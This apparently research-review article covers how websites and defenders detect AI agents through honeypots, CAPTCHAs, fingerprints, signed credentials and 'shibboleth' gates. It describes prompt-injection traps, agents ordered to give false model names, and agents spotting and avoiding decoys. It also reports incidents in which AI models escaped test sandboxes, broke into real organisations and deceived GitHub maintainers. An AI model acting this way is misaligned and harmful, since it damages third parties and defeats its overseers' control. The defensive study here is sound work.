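# Detecting AI agents on the open web: traps, CAPTCHAs, fingerprints and signed credentials

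## What is an AI agent on the web, and what would it mean to detect one?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Many agents now read web pages, fill in forms, buy things online and sometimes attack systems, and website operators often cannot tell them from human visitors. Researchers and security companies have tried to detect agents with decoys, puzzles and technical fingerprints. An alternative is for agents to announce themselves.

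Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Oslo on Friday. The agent opens the airline's site in a browser, types the two cities, picks the date, chooses a fare and pays. The airline's server receives requests from what looks like an ordinary copy of Chrome, and nothing in them has to identify the sender as an agent. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a mock flight-booking page as one of three tests for seven browsing agents (agents that operate a web browser). All seven completed every test, typically within three minutes, though the slowest took up to ten minutes to book the flight.

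Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) traces the airline's difficulty to the design of the web. Cloudflare filters traffic for more than a fifth of websites, but it sees only requests, not the person or program behind them. A request carries a network address, some details of the encrypted connection and whatever else the visiting software is set to send, such as a "user agent" line naming the browser.

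On the traveller's side, the model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, runs its actions and returns the results. At each step, the harness describes the current page to the model using text taken from the page's underlying structure, an annotated screenshot, or both. The model outputs an instruction, such as to click a particular button. The harness passes this to the browser, then describes the changed page, and the cycle repeats. The airline's server receives only the resulting clicks and form entries.

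### Kinds of automated visitor

Most automated visitors are not agents in this sense. A training crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, copies pages in bulk to train language models. Search crawlers copy pages to build an index. An assistant's fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, collects a page when somebody asks a chatbot a question that needs it. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that such crawlers and fetchers can work with very simple software, which downloads the raw page but cannot run the JavaScript that makes modern sites interactive.

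Scripted browsers are closer to agents. A programmer uses a tool such as Selenium or Playwright to specify in advance what a real browser should click and type. The browser runs JavaScript as a person's browser would, but the script tends to break when the site does something the programmer did not foresee, such as showing a CAPTCHA (a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs). A browsing agent often controls its browser through the same tools, but a model picks the next action after reading the page, so an unexpected pop-up need not end the visit.

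The industry's labels do not match these distinctions exactly. Cloudflare sorts AI traffic into search, training and "agent", and Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules* defines the last as automation acting for a person, usually in real time. This covers both a model operating Chrome and ChatGPT-User, which may fetch one page without clicking anything. Readers of statistics about "agents" need to check which of the two are included.

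Where an agent runs matters as much for detection as what it does. A cloud agent operates a browser in a data centre, so its requests come from a hosting or technology company's addresses, which few people browse from. Some cloud agents also identify themselves. Google, for example, puts "Google-Agent" in the user agent line of the agents it hosts and publishes the addresses they use.

A local agent runs on the user's own machine, either as a browser extension (Claude for Chrome) or as a browser with the agent built in (ChatGPT Atlas). Its requests go through the user's home connection. Most of these products build on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, so their user agent line is generic. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the IP address nor the user agent line can separate such an agent from a person. An extension also has the screen size, fonts and language settings of the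 user's computer.

A person and an agent can each control part of the same visit, so the whole visit can't always be classified as human or bot. In *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, Lee and Elmore describe a customer who browses an online shop themselves and then leaves the checkout to an assistant. They report that Cloudflare's monitoring of whole sessions often detects shifts from human to agent and back.

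### How much traffic is automated?

Bots made 35.49% of all web requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data. The figure includes all automated visitors, most of them unrelated to agents, and every request they made, whether for a page, an image or a script.

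*Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a much higher and more widely repeated figure from the same network: Cloudflare found that bots made 57.5% of requests for webpages in June. The two figures are compatible. A person's browser may fetch dozens of files to display one page, while a simple crawler fetches only the page, so bots probably make up a larger share when only page requests are counted. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, written for Cloudflare, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say that more than half of "traffic on the Internet" is now non-human, but a count of page requests can't support so broad a claim.

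The number of requests also doesn't show the number of visitors. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the engineer Sandi Besen points out that one question to a research agent can set off something like 20 searches. The criteria for classifying visitors as bots or people can change too. On 24 September the bot share jumped by about two points, with jumps on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker's analyst suspects that Cloudflare changed what it classes as automated.

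Agents that act on pages still generate only a small share of traffic. *Measuring the AI-Driven Internet with The 2026 State of AI Traffic* (Edwards, 2026), written for the bot-detection company HUMAN Security, reports that their traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, or roughly eightyfold. It grew from almost nothing, and *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, a summary of the same data, describes it as still a tiny percentage of the total. Training crawlers accounted for 67.5% of the AI-driven traffic that HUMAN observed.

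Osmonbekov notes that detection systems can measure only automation that declares itself or matches a known pattern. If a local agent does neither, all these statistics count it as a person.

### Four questions inside one

"Is this visitor an AI agent?" combines four questions a site might have: whether the visitor is automated, whether a language model is controlling it, which model and harness it uses, and for whom it acts and with what intent. Evidence that answers one of these can leave the others unanswered.

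Clear signs of remote control in a browser show that the visitor is automated, but not that it is an AI agent. A simple price-checking script and an agent may both use Playwright and leave the same signs. To establish that a language model is involved, a site needs evidence that the visitor reads and responds to text, such as the visitor following an instruction on the page that a human would not see.

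Identifying the model is harder still, because a developer can run one model in several harnesses, or change the model inside a harness and leave the rest alone. Wang and colleagues built a classifier that distinguishes seven products, including two from OpenAI, and relies heavily on how each one types, scrolls and moves the mouse. These habits probably depend more on the harness than on the model. If so, recognising the product would not prove which model it was running at the time.

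None of this reveals an agent's purpose. Edwards describes an agent that looks at products, logs in to an account and checks out, and notes that it would behave the same way whether it was shopping for a customer or committing fraud. HUMAN's researchers have already seen attackers use an AI browser agent to try stolen card details. Knowing the operator's name does not fully reveal the purpose either. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* separates bots that a single operator runs for itself from "intermediary" services, which many different people can direct. A site may trust the company that runs such a service but have no reason to trust the person directing it.

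Which of the four matters depends on who is asking. An online shop mostly needs the last, because it wants to know whether a real customer is behind the order and has agreed to pay. Its customers may well be sending agents, so blocking all automation turns sales away. Whether a language model or a conventional script filled in the address matters less to the shop.

For a survey researcher, the order is almost reversed. The data are worthless unless people gave the answers, and a well-meaning respondent who has an agent fill in the questionnaire spoils them as much as a fraudster who collects the fee a hundred times. The researcher needs to know whether the visitor is automated and, above all, whether a language model wrote the replies, since a model can produce plausible opinions while a crude script leaves gibberish. Even a perfect test for browser automation would not be enough, because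 a person can copy a chatbot's answers into the form by hand.

A security team cares first about intent, because it will want to stop an attack whether a person, a script or a model is behind it. Knowing which of these is behind the attack then helps the team plan its response, since a model can change tactics when blocked and a fixed script cannot. Identifying the model and harness may also help the team link intrusions or work out which company to contact.

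Cloudflare argues that sites should look at behaviour and intent, and that "bots vs. humans" is the wrong distinction because "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans". This is persuasive for shops and security teams, but it fails for survey researchers, who need human respondents.

### Inference and declaration

A site can get its answers in two ways. It can infer what a visitor is, or the visitor can tell it.

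Inference uses traps, tests and traces. The classic trap is a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate users, set up to study whoever accesses it. Newer traps target language models with prompt injection, in which the owner places text where a model will read it and hopes the model will treat it as an instruction. CAPTCHAs are the familiar test. Traces are what a visitor leaves unintentionally. They include the browser fingerprint (the combination of settings and properties that a browser reveals), the TLS fingerprint (a pattern in the first message of an encrypted connection that reflects the software making it) and the behavioural fingerprint (a pattern in how the visitor types, scrolls, clicks and pauses).

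An agent can declare itself by putting a name in the user agent line of its requests, but any program can copy that name. A published list of network addresses is better evidence, and a cryptographic signature on each request, as in the draft standard Web Bot Auth, is better still. When visitors name themselves honestly, a site can set different rules for each. For example, OpenAI's search and training crawlers use different names, so a site owner can use robots.txt, a file of requests to crawlers, to allow the search crawler and ask the training crawler to stay out.

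Inferring that a visitor is an agent requires no cooperation from the visitor, but the inference may be wrong, and Cloudflare concedes that the signals used for inference can also be used to track people around the web. A valid signature leaves little doubt about who operates the agent that sends it, but it does not help detect agents that send none. Wang and colleagues stress that malicious operators can decline to identify themselves and that some legitimate ones do not bother. A missing signature therefore proves very little, since people do not sign their requests either.

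### Measuring whether detection works

Detection studies report their results using a few standard measures, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a site receives 1,000 visits, 100 from agents and 900 from people, and a detector flags 125 of them, 80 from agents and 45 from people.

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of agents that the detector flags. Here it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of people it wrongly flags as agents, which is 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, which is 80 out of 125, or 64%. More than a third of the flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector flags only 5% of people. Precision drops when agents make up a smaller share of visitors, even if the detector stays the same.

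The F1 score folds precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For the example, F1 is about 0.71. A low value for either measure lowers the score, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by flagging everybody or by flagging only the one visitor it is sure of. But F1 does not count the people the detector correctly let through, so it is a poor guide to how much trouble a site's human visitors will have. In studies that try to name the agent, mistaking one product for another also lowers the score, although that mistake harms no human visitor.

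To calculate any of these figures, researchers must know what each visitor was. Wang and colleagues arranged this with a honeysite, a decoy website built to record how known visitors behave. They gave every agent and every human volunteer a private version of the site at an address containing ten random characters, and the server refused all other requests. Anyone who leaves a honeypot open to the whole internet has to infer what each visitor was from the visit itself, and usually can't check whether the inference was right.

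## What have honeypots caught on the live internet?

A honeypot has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspect without turning a customer away. The owner still has to work out whether each one is an AI agent, a conventional script or a person.

### Palisade's decoy server

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, set up a honeypot to detect AI agents in late 2024. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2025) describes a server that seemed to accept weakly protected logins over SSH, a protocol for typing commands on a distant computer. The researchers adapted it from Cowrie, an open-source honeypot, and ran it at ten network addresses in various countries. To attract attackers, they gave it official-looking domain names, including one that suggested a defence agency, and made sure it appeared in Shodan and Censys, search engines that hackers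 use to find exposed machines.

To tell agents from scripts, the researchers placed prompt injections in the welcome text, in the output of common commands and in some of the files. A note in the welcome text, addressed to "LLM", posed as a message from the agent's own user and asked the agent to enter a made-up command before continuing its task. Another note explained that the command had to include the name of the first US president. A conventional script has no reason to enter a command that doesn't exist, and it can't work out the missing name. If a visitor entered the command with the right name, the server asked for a poem about the visitor's original purpose and goals, which the researchers hoped would lead an agent to disclose its instructions.

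A curious person could also obey the note, so Reworr and Volkov added a timing test. Agents they had built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people needed several seconds to read the note and type. Most of the scripts that attacked the server were just as fast as the agents, so a quick reply suggests an agent only if it also obeys the note, which a script is unlikely to do.

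In about three months the server recorded 8,130,731 attempts, and Reworr and Volkov flagged eight of them as potential AI agents, roughly one per million. "Potential" means only that the visitor responded to a prompt injection. Palisade calls an agent "confirmed" if it also passes the timing test. One session that Reworr and Volkov describe also passed the timing test, with a median response time of 1.7 seconds, although the visitor never revealed its instructions. In another, the visitor often took more than ten seconds between commands, and they think it was probably a person who happened to comply.

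The eight may therefore include people, and they exclude any agent that read the note and ignored it. "One per million" is also a share of attempts, not of attackers. A script that guesses passwords may try many thousands of times, whereas an agent may need only one session. Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, the project's public dashboard, lists one address that made 156,368 attempts.

In December 2025 the dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. The 14 is also a count of attempts, which came from only seven addresses. Two of those addresses, which made six of the attempts, are almost adjacent and probably belong to one network. The rate of potential agents had fallen to 0.84 per million attempts, but this is weak evidence of a trend. Roughly half of all the attempts date from the first three months, so the server was receiving far less traffic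 per month in 2025, and the later period added only six detections.

### Other live decoys

Several security companies ran decoys in 2026 that imitate AI systems, but their results count requests and attacks, not agents. Matt Lenhard's company Vectoral put 14 decoys online in late October, each made to look like a badly configured server that would let anyone use a language model for free. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) reports 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses in four weeks. Roughly three quarters of the requests only took inventory, for example by asking which models the server offered, and about 6% of the addresses asked a model to generate anything. A simple script can do all of this. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts on similar decoys. That figure also includes any attack on the decoys, whether or not an agent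 carried it out.

A decoy tool server comes a little closer to counting agents, because agents often reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software. According to OffSeq's *AI-Native security platform*, researchers left an unprotected MCP server online between May and July 2026. About 1,000 sources reached it, 596 of them used the protocol, and 24 went on to exploit the server, mostly in search of credentials. Tool calls rose from 39 in May to 877 by mid-July. But scripts can use MCP too, so none of these figures is a count of agents.

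One decoy did catch an unmistakable agent, by accident. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises an August 2026 diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that monitors attacks. Somebody had found a decoy model server and included it in a service offering "free" language models. A coding agent then connected to the decoy as its model and sent it the session history, working directories and a list of available tools. Websites don't receive such evidence from visitors, and the decoy did only because it had taken the place of the agent's model.

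A web honeypot with prompt injections in its pages is more like Palisade's. A summary on daily.dev describes one suspected agent that sent the honeypot 58 requests in 19 minutes through Tor, an anonymising network. The visitor switched between several tools, picked up fake credentials from comments in the page's code and changed its strategy midway. These are plausible signs of a language model, but they come from one visitor, whose identity nobody established.

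Commands can point to an agent even without a prompt injection for it to answer. On 10 May 2026 an attacker broke into a server running marimo, a data analysis program, and used credentials from the server to copy an internal database. Clark (2026) argues in *AI agent at the wheel*, written for the security company Sysdig, that a language model directed the later stages. The commands included a comment in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do". The attacker also inserted separators that would help a program read the output, and reused a password found moments earlier. Clark concedes that a well-made script could show any one of the formatting signs, but bases the argument on their appearing together.

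Parts of Clark's argument do not fully support the conclusion. The attacker may have read the table name "credential" in a list of tables requested eight seconds earlier, though Clark treats the interest in that table as a guess that only a model would make. The five blocks printed in the article are between 8 and 22 seconds apart, although Clark says the commands came at a sub-second pace. If the attacker was an agent, gaps that long would probably have been too slow for Palisade's timing test, leaving it among the "potential" cases at best.

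The machines may have been decoys. Clark doesn't say, but The Hacker News (2026) notes that attackers had previously used the same flaw against honeypots.

### Attacks that came to light by other routes

The best evidence about an attacking agent in 2026 came from a mistake that exposed the attacker's files. Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran the DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent and directed it through Telegram. In response to one command, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which opened the whole workspace to the internet. Unit 42 found access keys, target lists and logs of the agent's sessions, so it could identify the model and harness and follow the agent's decisions without inferring them from the target's side.

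In a session on 7 May, the agent looked for exposed copies of a program called Langflow but failed to break in. It then searched for a more promising weakness, chose another program, n8n, and sampled about 100 of the 25,209 exposed systems in China. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the attack needed a form open to anyone, and the agent found none. The attacker, working by hand, stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 marimo servers.

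Before Unit 42 shared any findings, OpenAI's safety systems had already disabled an account that OpenAI believes is linked to the campaign. A model's provider receives the attacker's instructions to the model, which the target never sees. Anthropic discovered an espionage campaign in the same way. In September 2025, it detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and traced it to a group that it believes the Chinese state sponsored. It reported the campaign that November.

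In a later case, which Unit 42 described in September 2026, AI agents helped an attacker take over much of a company's network in less than ten hours. The attacker also had the agents leave behind an 80-page report on the company's security failings. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the attacker claimed during ransom negotiations to have used frontier models. The attacker had reason to exaggerate, but the investigators also found signs of several agents running in parallel and of files that passed information between sessions.

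The most serious disclosures involved agents that had not been sent by criminals. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into its infrastructure. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits its own monitoring with detecting the break-in. That monitoring uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise. The company then used other models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It could tell that an agent was responsible, but not which model the agent used.

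Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had done it during a test of their hacking ability, after escaping an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They had gone to Hugging Face to look for the test's solutions.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI recognised that its own models were responsible. In its first statement, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not make clear who knew what, or when. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the decisive alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public, and the link between the alert and the Hugging Face incident to 20 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was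 told they had already been revoked. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff did not realise the models had broken out again until Hugging Face's disclosure. One OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the people who handled a related incident in early July did not grasp what this meant.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations after being told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected the intrusion. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed.

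An automatic defence did intervene in one of the three. A Claude model had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. PyPI's defences had to detect that the code was harmful, but not that an agent had written it.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found models creating fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and deceiving the people who maintained projects there. The testing company Irregular found that OpenAI models had broken into a real website that shared its name with a fictional target. Meta disclosed a similar mistake.

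The evidence of these intrusions came from exposed files, security monitoring and records of what the models had done. Unit 42's account of the exposed workspace doesn't mention a trap, and neither do Hugging Face, OpenAI or Anthropic when they explain how they found the intrusions.

### What a low count can show

Palisade's eight detections could mean that few attackers were using agents, that their agents seldom visited SSH decoys, or that agents visited and did not reveal themselves. If all eight were agents, then even if only one agent in a hundred obeyed the notes, there would have been about 800 agent sessions among the 8.1 million attempts, or one in 10,000. Unless almost every agent ignored the notes, agents made up a very small part of the traffic to these servers in late 2024 and early 2025.

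That conclusion can't be carried over to other targets or to the end of 2026. Criminals have since started using agents. According to the FBI, as cited in Xcelcor's *ArtexPot hacks back the ARTEX AI tool* (2026), they have used an attack agent called ARTEX since at least August 2026. An agent that chooses its targets may also never find a particular decoy. The one Unit 42 studied searched for Langflow and n8n installations, so its results would not have included a plain SSH server. OpenAI's models were searching for the answers to a test, which a fake defence server did not seem to offer.

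Other agents search less selectively. In one of Anthropic's incidents, a model that could not reach its intended target scanned roughly 9,000 others, and a search that wide could easily include a honeypot. The agent might still move on after finding one. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which attack agents recognised and avoided decoys.

*Decoys, safe AI hacking help cyberdefenders counter AI-powered attacks* (Chee, 2026) describes contrary evidence that AI models often fall for decoys. But an agent can steal a fake password and still ignore a note that asks it to type a strange command. Palisade would then know only that it had an attacker, and would not count the session as a potential agent. Pasquini and colleagues say that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to resist injected instructions, so Palisade's notes probably miss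 a larger share of agents than they used to. Reworr and Volkov's published tests of those notes used GPT-4o, and provide no rate for correcting a count of newer agents.

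## Do capable agents still fall for traps that ask what they are?

The first attack agents were easy to mislead. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) planted deceptive text as a defence in 11 practice machines, computers with deliberate weaknesses for security students to break into. They then ran PentestGPT, an early harness for security testing, with GPT-4o as its model, three times on each machine with the defence in place and three times without. The agent failed every time it encountered the deceptive text, which the researchers reported as a 100% success rate for the defence.

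The attacker's weakness partly explains that number. Even without defences, the agent never broke into four of the 11 machines. PentestGPT kept only its last five commands in its chat history, and tools like it usually needed a person to run each command and paste back the result.

In separate tests, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues showed single pieces of planted text to PentestGPT and two similar tools, AutoAttacker and PenHeal, running on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The text had its intended effect in 55% to 68% of cases, depending on the model. One crude example was a line stating that a machine had no vulnerabilities, which could lead an agent to report that it had found none. A subtler trap was a password with special characters that a person and a model copy differently, so the version entered would show which of them had read it.

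Most of these tricks gave the agent false information without telling it what to do. When the researchers reworded them as prompt injections, the success rate generally fell, often because the model or its provider's filters detected the manipulation. The researchers doubted that injection would last as a defence. Two earlier honeypots had depended on it. Palisade's used it to make agents reveal themselves, and Mantis, described in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024), used it to mislead attackers and sabotage their work.

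A trap also has to be somewhere the agent will go. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, put decoys beside a real leaked key on a mock data service. A small language model took the real key and never touched the decoys in two sessions, each with a different kind of decoy. When Ghifiardi replaced the real key with a fake one, another small model used the fake in 19 of 20 sessions. A plausible explanation is that an agent that has found a working route has little reason to explore, but the two experiments also used different tasks and models, which could have affected the results.

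### How a shibboleth trap works

Pasquini and colleagues wanted to identify an attacker's model and harness from the target's side, without the exposed files that Unit 42 had used. A target's owner can't question the model, but can decide what a visitor must supply to get something valuable, so the researchers made self-identification a requirement for getting it. They named their method after a biblical story in which people gave away their origin by how they pronounced "shibboleth".

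The main example is a decoy MCP server that seems to hold the keys and database passwords for a group of electrical substations. The MCP standard's optional sampling feature lets a server request text from the visitor's model. The decoy makes this feature compulsory and adds a field for the model's name. An agent that leaves the field empty, or enters a name from a list of common fakes, gets an error message that repeats the requirement. After connecting and requesting a site's keys, the agent must supply three short texts: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. The server releases the keys when it accepts the last text.

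Real companies often require paperwork like this before a change, and nothing in the exchange tells the agent to drop its task. Pasquini and colleagues concede that the boundary between this technique and prompt injection is fuzzy. They base the distinction on the request coming from the service's rules and containing no instruction addressed to the model.

They call each thing an agent can do on the target a gate, and they rate a gate by how differently different attackers use it:

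δ(g) = the average of TV(g(A), g(B)) over pairs of different attackers A and B

Here g(A) is the probability distribution over the inputs that attacker A might give at gate g, and TV is the total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are. If a gate accepts only two answers, and one agent picks the first 90% of the time while another picks it 30% of the time, the distance between them is 0.6. δ is 0 at a gate that all attackers use in the same way, and 1 if no two attackers ever give the same input, in which case a single visit is enough to tell them apart.

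Nobody can calculate δ exactly for a real decoy, so the researchers automated the search for good gates. Claude Opus 5 designs a decoy, several agents attack it, and another agent uses the records to try to tell the attackers apart. The attackers then answer questions about why they acted as they did and whether they suspected a honeypot, all worded as if from their operator. A further agent revises the decoy, and the cycle repeats.

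The researchers tested the finished traps on 15 models. They ran the models in three general-purpose harnesses, Hermes Agent, OpenClaw and OpenCode, and in Claude Code, which they used only with Claude Opus 5. Each run had one of seven tasks, such as collecting credentials or getting in unnoticed. Besides the MCP server, the traps included an SSH server and a change-approval desk that used A2A, a protocol for messages between agents.

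### The names agents give

Declared evidence is whatever name the agent enters when the service requires one. Agents gave their true model name at some point in 89% of runs, but often gave false ones too. In about a third of runs they gave at least one false name, frequently a retired model's. On the MCP trap, 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers suggest that such names are common in training data, or that some models learned them by training on another company's model.

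In one especially inconsistent run, an agent using Grok 4.6 first called itself GPT-4o. About three minutes later it gave its true name once, then went back to other names within half a second. By the end it had sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names, some of them variant spellings.

Pasquini and colleagues deal with this by discarding placeholders and commonly borrowed names, then accepting the first remaining name. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name the agent gave. It can also identify a model that nobody has tested, because the agent supplies the model's name.

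### Evidence from writing and timing

Behavioural evidence comes from how an agent does its work. When models write the same kind of change record, they differ in wording and in which details they include. The researchers call this a model's accent.

Their classifier breaks each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives most weight to the sequences that few other texts contain. It averages the results over everything the agent wrote in a run, which gives a fingerprint f. It then compares f with a stored template T for each known model, and picks the model m for which this is largest:

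cos(f − μ, Tₘ − μ)

The cosine measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Subtracting μ, the average over all the stored runs, removes what the texts have in common, such as the standard vocabulary of a change record. The researchers can add a new model by storing a few of its runs, without retraining anything.

With 15 candidates, a guess would be right about 7% of the time. These are the shares of runs in which each kind of evidence identified the right model:

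| Evidence | MCP server | A2A change desk | SSH server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Writing style | 45% | 54% | none collected |
| Both | 91% | 92% | none collected |

The combined accuracy stayed between 90% and 92% when the researchers withheld a whole harness, or a whole type of task, from the classifier's training data. Accuracy from writing style alone was less stable, and fell to 36% on the MCP trap for unfamiliar tasks. Most of the combined accuracy comes from the declared names, so it depends on agents naming themselves.

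An agent's shell commands can also reveal which family of models it runs on. Pasquini and colleagues cite Trace, an earlier system that identified the right family from these commands in 98% of sessions. But Trace had only seven models to choose from, one per family, all attacking in a single scenario.

Writing style reveals little about the harness, so the researchers built a separate decoy to identify it, a fake controller for updating a fleet of servers. Its log exposes three credentials in different formats. Some harnesses hide parts of anything that looks like a password before it reaches the model, and their rules for what to hide differ. Which credential the agent later tries to use, and whether it is complete, therefore narrows down which harness it is using. The decoy also delays one response by 150 seconds, because harnesses differ in how long they let a command run, and records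 whether an agent's requests arrive together or one at a time.

The researchers read the source code of about twenty harnesses and wrote their rules before running the test. The rules identified the right harness in 92% of runs across the four they tested. The evidence was decisive in 44% of runs, and the identification was correct in all of them. Most of the other correct identifications relied on weaker evidence. One of the four harnesses, Claude Code, ran only with Claude Opus 5, so its result can't be used to distinguish the harness's behavior from the model's.

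### Gates compared with prompt injection

Pasquini and colleagues also tested whether a prompt injection would work as well as the gate. Five models, including Claude Opus 5, each attacked several versions of the MCP server, three times per version. One version had the gate, and two instead had a prompt injection instructing the agent to report its model and harness to an address on the server before continuing. Agents revealed their true model name in 14 of 15 runs with the gate and in none of the 30 runs with an injection.

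Every agent that encountered an injection recognised it during the attack. To test whether this also led agents to identify the machine as a honeypot, the researchers excluded runs in which the agent had looked up the lab's name for the machine, because that name contained the word "trap". In 12 of the remaining 21 injection runs, the agent called the machine a honeypot or trap because of the injection. One agent told its operator that the address existed to collect the fingerprints of AI agents. With the gate, no agent treated the request for a model name as hostile during the attack, although two of nine mentioned it when the researchers questioned them afterwards.

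The comparison somewhat favoured the gate, because agents had to satisfy it to reach the keys but could ignore the injection and lose nothing. The researchers had also copied the injection word for word from a published test, so the models may have learned to recognise it. A better injection might get more names, though Pasquini and colleagues expect that optimising one for this purpose would produce something like a gate.

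The injections prompted agents to send something to the reporting address 27 times. Each reply was an empty message, a placeholder such as "test-model", or the wrong model name that one version of the injection had used for the agent. Palisade wanted to find out whether a language model was present at all, so a false answer is nearly as useful as a true one. But the agent may recognise the trap and tell its operator.

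### Agents with orders to lie

An attacker who knows about the gates can order an agent to give a false name. Pasquini and colleagues tried this on the A2A desk with six models, using the names of three real models that were not among the six. The agents obeyed in 92% of runs and gave their own name in the rest, so the accuracy of declared evidence fell from 95% to 8%.

The order barely affected the classifier, which identified the right model from its writing in 81% of runs without the order and 77% with it. The combined method did as badly as the declarations because it accepted any plausible name. When the researchers changed it to use writing style if it had no template for the declared model, its accuracy rose from 8% to 79%. This is only a partial repair, and they tested it against only those three names.

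The 81% is well above the 54% achieved from writing style on the same desk in the main experiment, probably because this test was easier. It used only six of the 15 models and a single task, and the classifier had been trained on every model, harness and task in it. The small drop to 77% suggests that ordering these models to hide their names does little to change how they write, but the 77% itself isn't evidence that a defender could identify three out of four lying agents on the open internet.

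### Noticing a trap and avoiding it

The agents in the injection test kept attacking after they had spotted the injection. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, found similar behavior in a larger study for the security company Horizon3.ai. They showed 21 models fake file listings, web requests and similar material, and asked them to mark what they would attack. The models marked the bait 78.5% of the time, against 37% for human security testers in an earlier study. When a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it still marked the trap for attack about 73% of the time. Models that noticed more traps were no better at avoiding them.

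But this was a questionnaire, and *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) points out that each model answered in a single step, without tools or memory. Marking a suspicious line has no downside in such a test, and the model can't check whether a password works.

Fakes have also fooled an agent that could act. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) planted fake secrets in web applications, then had ARTEX, the attack agent that criminals have used, attack the applications under the control of a DeepSeek model. Although it was instructed to be sceptical of convenient finds, ARTEX reported a fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it labelled another item a decoy.

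Besides planting fake secrets, Roh and colleagues send a visitor to an isolated copy of the application once it touches a decoy or attacks a spot they predicted. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker, this reduced successful attacks on the real applications from 26 of 40 to 5 of 40, although the researchers had used the same tasks to design the defence. A trap that detects an attacker by its actions can work even if the attacker doesn't believe what it finds there.

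An agent's suspicion can even help the defender. In Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), one trap was a fake security report that labelled the real targets as decoys. Four of the seven models tested reached at least one real objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some gave up early without touching targets they could have exploited. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had already found that the versions of their agent that avoided the most traps also avoided much harmless information.

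Tracebit sells deception products, but its results also show the limits of deception. When it used nine techniques together, those four models reached no objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs. Tracebit says more capable models have been harder to deceive. Developers can also make agents considerably better at recognising decoys, according to research that Pasquini and colleagues cite.

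### From the laboratory to ordinary websites

A shibboleth trap helps its owner find out which agent is attacking, but not whether a visitor is an agent at all. The classifier always picks the nearest model it knows, so it would name a model even if a person had filled in the change record. Pasquini and colleagues didn't test the trap on human visitors, so they had no false positive rate to report. The trap is also impractical for a shop, which could hardly ask customers to name their model and write a risk assessment before they pay. To detect agents among ordinary visitors, researchers have turned to the fingerprints that browsing agents leave.

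Taking the bait doesn't prove hostile intent. In one of Ghifiardi's experiments, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but still fetched the fake key and preferred it to its own, so it lost access to the service. The experiment tested only one small model, but it undermines the usual assumption that no legitimate visitor would touch a honeypot's decoy, since an honest agent may pick up whatever looks useful.

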